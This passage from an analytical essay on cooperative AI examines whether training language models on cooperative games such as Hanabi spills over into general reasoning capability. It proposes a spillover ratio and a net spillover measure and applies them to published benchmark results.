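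Ramesh and colleagues also recommend games like Hanabi as a safer way to develop "robust, general-purpose reasoning capabilities". They cite transfer to mathematics, though their own AIME results barely show it. The recommendation still bears on whether cooperative skill can be advanced separately, because it presents training for cooperation as a way to improve general capability too. If other developers train on these games for that purpose, they will choose the versions that transfer most to other tasks.

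### A spillover ratio

Points on different tests aren't comparable, so a claim about spillover needs a common unit. One option is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of scores on that test across a fixed set of models. The spillover ratio is then

$$S = \frac{\Delta G / \sigma_G}{\Delta C / \sigma_C},$$

where $\Delta G$ and $\Delta C$ are the gains on a general test and a cooperative test, and $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_C$ are the two standard deviations. A ratio of 0 means no spillover. A ratio of 1 means that the training moved the model equally far on both tests, relative to how much models usually differ.

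The Hanabi study comes closest to supplying the numbers. Eight of the 17 models in its main comparison reason at length. If those eight average about 15 points and the other nine about 7, which roughly fits the reported ranges, the standard deviation across all 17 is about 4. The trained model's gain of 7.5 points at Hanabi is then about 1.9 standard deviations.

The other standard deviations are harder to estimate, because Ramesh and colleagues ran the outside tests only on their own model, before and after training. If each is 20 points, the gains of 11.5 points in the guessing game, 1.3 on AIME and 6.4 on EventQA's longest texts give the following ratios.

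| Measure of cooperation | AIME 2025 as the general test | EventQA, longest texts, as the general test |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Group guessing game | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The largest ratio is about sixteen times the smallest, although the model and training are the same. The bottom right figure doesn't depend on the guess of 20 points, as long as scores on the guessing game and EventQA are equally spread out.

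The spillover looks small next to the gain on Hanabi because the model trained on Hanabi. The guessing game is a better measure of cooperative skill that carries over, though the gain there may not reflect better cooperation. For general reasoning, 30 AIME problems are too few to measure a gain of 1.3 points reliably, because chance could add or remove several points even with ten attempts at each problem.

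The 0.03 figure supports separability and the 0.56 figure counts against it, but neither is wrong given its assumptions. To settle on one, researchers would have to agree beforehand which tests count as general and which as cooperative, then run all of them on the same models.

Even this rough calculation isn't possible for other studies. Yuan and colleagues give Mini Hanabi scores for only two untrained models, and the larger one scores lower, so the scores don't provide a usable standard deviation. The competitive studies, such as Li and colleagues' work on GAMESMITH, report general scores but no cooperative ones, while the bargaining studies report only cooperative scores.

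The ratio is also unreliable when the cooperative gain is small. Tabacof and Joglekar's largest seller raised the joint result by only 0.005 at the standard learning rate, so almost any gain in mathematics would produce a very large ratio. If the cooperative score falls while the general score rises, as in two rows of the MARSHAL table above, the ratio turns negative and looks better than zero, even though this is the worst outcome for someone who wants differential progress. Researchers should therefore publish both gains and treat the ratio as a summary.

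### Does general ability already bring cooperative skill?

Gains in general capability can also improve cooperative skill. If models become good partners simply by becoming more capable, research on cooperation has less to add, regardless of how much its own training improves general reasoning.

Results from Hanabi give some support to this idea. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 have the same number of parameters, but only R1 reasons at length. In Ramesh and colleagues' tests, R1 is in the higher-scoring group and V3 is in the lower-scoring one. Grok-3-mini, which also reasons at length, easily outscores the full-sized Grok-3, which doesn't. Developers built these reasoning abilities mainly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so in these cases general training seems to have improved cooperative skill too.

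General ability did not bring all of the cooperative skill. After training on rated moves, a four-billion-parameter model scored 4.2 points higher at Hanabi than GPT-4.1, a commercial model with far broader knowledge. Size alone didn't help in MARSHAL either. Before any game training, Qwen3-8B scored 27.0% on Mini Hanabi and Qwen3-4B scored 30.0%, even though the larger model scored ten points higher on reasoning tests in debate. After training on the same three games, they reached 55.3% and 54.3% respectively. The untrained scores may partly reflect replies that were too long or in the wrong format, but even then, the stronger reasoner hadn't learned to take its turn properly.

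*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 leading models on a maze-solving task. Models that solved mazes well alone did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves, and the drop was especially severe in distilled models. The paper calls the results an existence proof that collaboration is a distinct capability.

A drop in score from solo to paired work doesn't by itself prove that cooperation is a distinct skill. If every model scored 70% as well in a pair as it does alone, all of them would show a collaboration gap, but the best solo model would also be the best partner, and pair scores would add no information to solo scores. Showing a distinct skill requires models that perform equally well alone but unequally in pairs. The distilled models are better evidence, since their losses were larger than one would expect from a fixed percentage drop. They may have learned to imitate how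 a strong model solves problems without learning how it works with a partner.

*MECoBench* (2026), which tests models that control agents in simulated physical environments, found that models that did better alone also tended to do better in pairs. But InternVL3.5 did well alone and struggled to cooperate, while the Gemma 4 models were particularly good at collaborating. The solo and paired tests used different kinds of task, and the paired tasks had tighter spatial constraints, so some of the difference between solo and paired performance may come from the tasks.

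Bargaining results are mixed too. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models often had more bargaining power, yet their trained buyer, with 30 billion parameters, took a larger share than models more than ten times its size. They observed that untrained models tend to put reaching an agreement ahead of getting a good price, give way within a few turns and sometimes reveal their own limits. Much of that sounds like disposition rather than a lack of skill, since a model that has learned to be agreeable may understand the seller well and still pay too much. The trained buyer's reward was its own share, so its success is better evidence of strategic skill than of cooperation.

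One way to fit these results together is to treat general reasoning and partner skill as links in a chain, so that the weaker one sets the limit:

$$C = \min(s, v).$$

If $s$ is 3 and $v$ is 5, only better reasoning will help, as it seems to have done for models that don't reason at length. If $s$ is 8 instead, more reasoning adds nothing, but partner training can raise the result by 3 before reasoning becomes the limit again. The strong solo performers in *The Collaboration Gap* look more like the second case. If this conjecture is right, cooperative skill should be easiest to improve separately in models that already reason well, until their partner skills catch up with their reasoning. An experiment could test this by giving a weak and a strong reasoner the same partner training and comparing their gains.

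### From spillover to "no advantage"

Step 5 wouldn't follow even if step 4 were true, because differential progress allows some spillover. If ordinary AI development raises both skills by one standard deviation, its spillover ratio is 1. Any cooperative training with a ratio below 1 would then shift the balance towards cooperation, and all four figures in the Hanabi table are below 1.

Spillovers are also common in safety work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's preferences, made them both better behaved and more useful. People disagree about whether it was good for safety overall, but few think the added usefulness is enough to decide that question.

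What counts for the pace of AI is how much a method adds beyond what developers could get anyway. Net spillover measures this by subtracting the gain from the best alternative use of the same budget:

$$N = \Delta G_{\text{cooperative}} - \Delta G_{\text{best alternative}}.$$

If cooperative training raises a general score by 3 points and the same compute used on mathematics problems raises it by 5, the net spillover is −2 points. A developer who wants general capability then has no reason to copy the cooperative training.

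Li and colleagues' comparison of games with ordinary reasoning problems gives a positive net figure for three of their models and a negative one for the fourth. However, the games were competitive, and the models were trained by imitation. The closest comparison for a cooperative game is between MARSHAL's two specialist models, one trained on Hanabi and the other on tic-tac-toe for the same number of steps. Working alone, the Hanabi model gained 1.3 points and the tic-tac-toe model gained 2.8, for a net of −1.5. Without the doubtful AQUA-RAT scores, the net is −2.0.

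Chance aside, all these figures can only overstate the true net spillover. Tic-tac-toe is probably not the best use of the compute, and a better alternative would lower the result further. The MARSHAL difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that training on Hanabi improves general reasoning more efficiently than the methods developers already have.

A low net figure is less reassuring when the compute would otherwise have gone unused, or when a method adds to the usual training. If a charity pays for training on games with compute that nobody would have used for mathematics, the whole gain is additional, though it hardly matters in a small model. SPIRAL's model gained about two points from games after training on mathematics problems, but without a run that used the extra time for more mathematics, nobody can say whether games were the better choice.

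The closest published reply to step 5 is in the essay *Cooperative AI*, which argues that other developers are building these capabilities anyway. For a new training method, the strength of that reply depends on the net spillover. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course advises researchers to consider the risks each time they choose what to study or publish, because publication is often irreversible.

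Both measures also leave out teamwork, because they score a model working alone. A developer who runs many agents together would count better teamwork as a gain in capability. MARSHAL's trained 8B model, for instance, improved AutoGen's results on ordinary reasoning tests at least partly by handling the conversation better. For such a developer, a gain in cooperative skill is already a general gain, so no training method will separate the two.

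How much this matters depends on what a team can do that one agent can't. In *The Collaboration Tax*, better coordination mostly recovers the performance the pair lost by splitting up a problem one agent could have handled. But in *MECoBench*, where collaboration was optional, most models benefited from a second agent, and weak and mid-level models benefited most.
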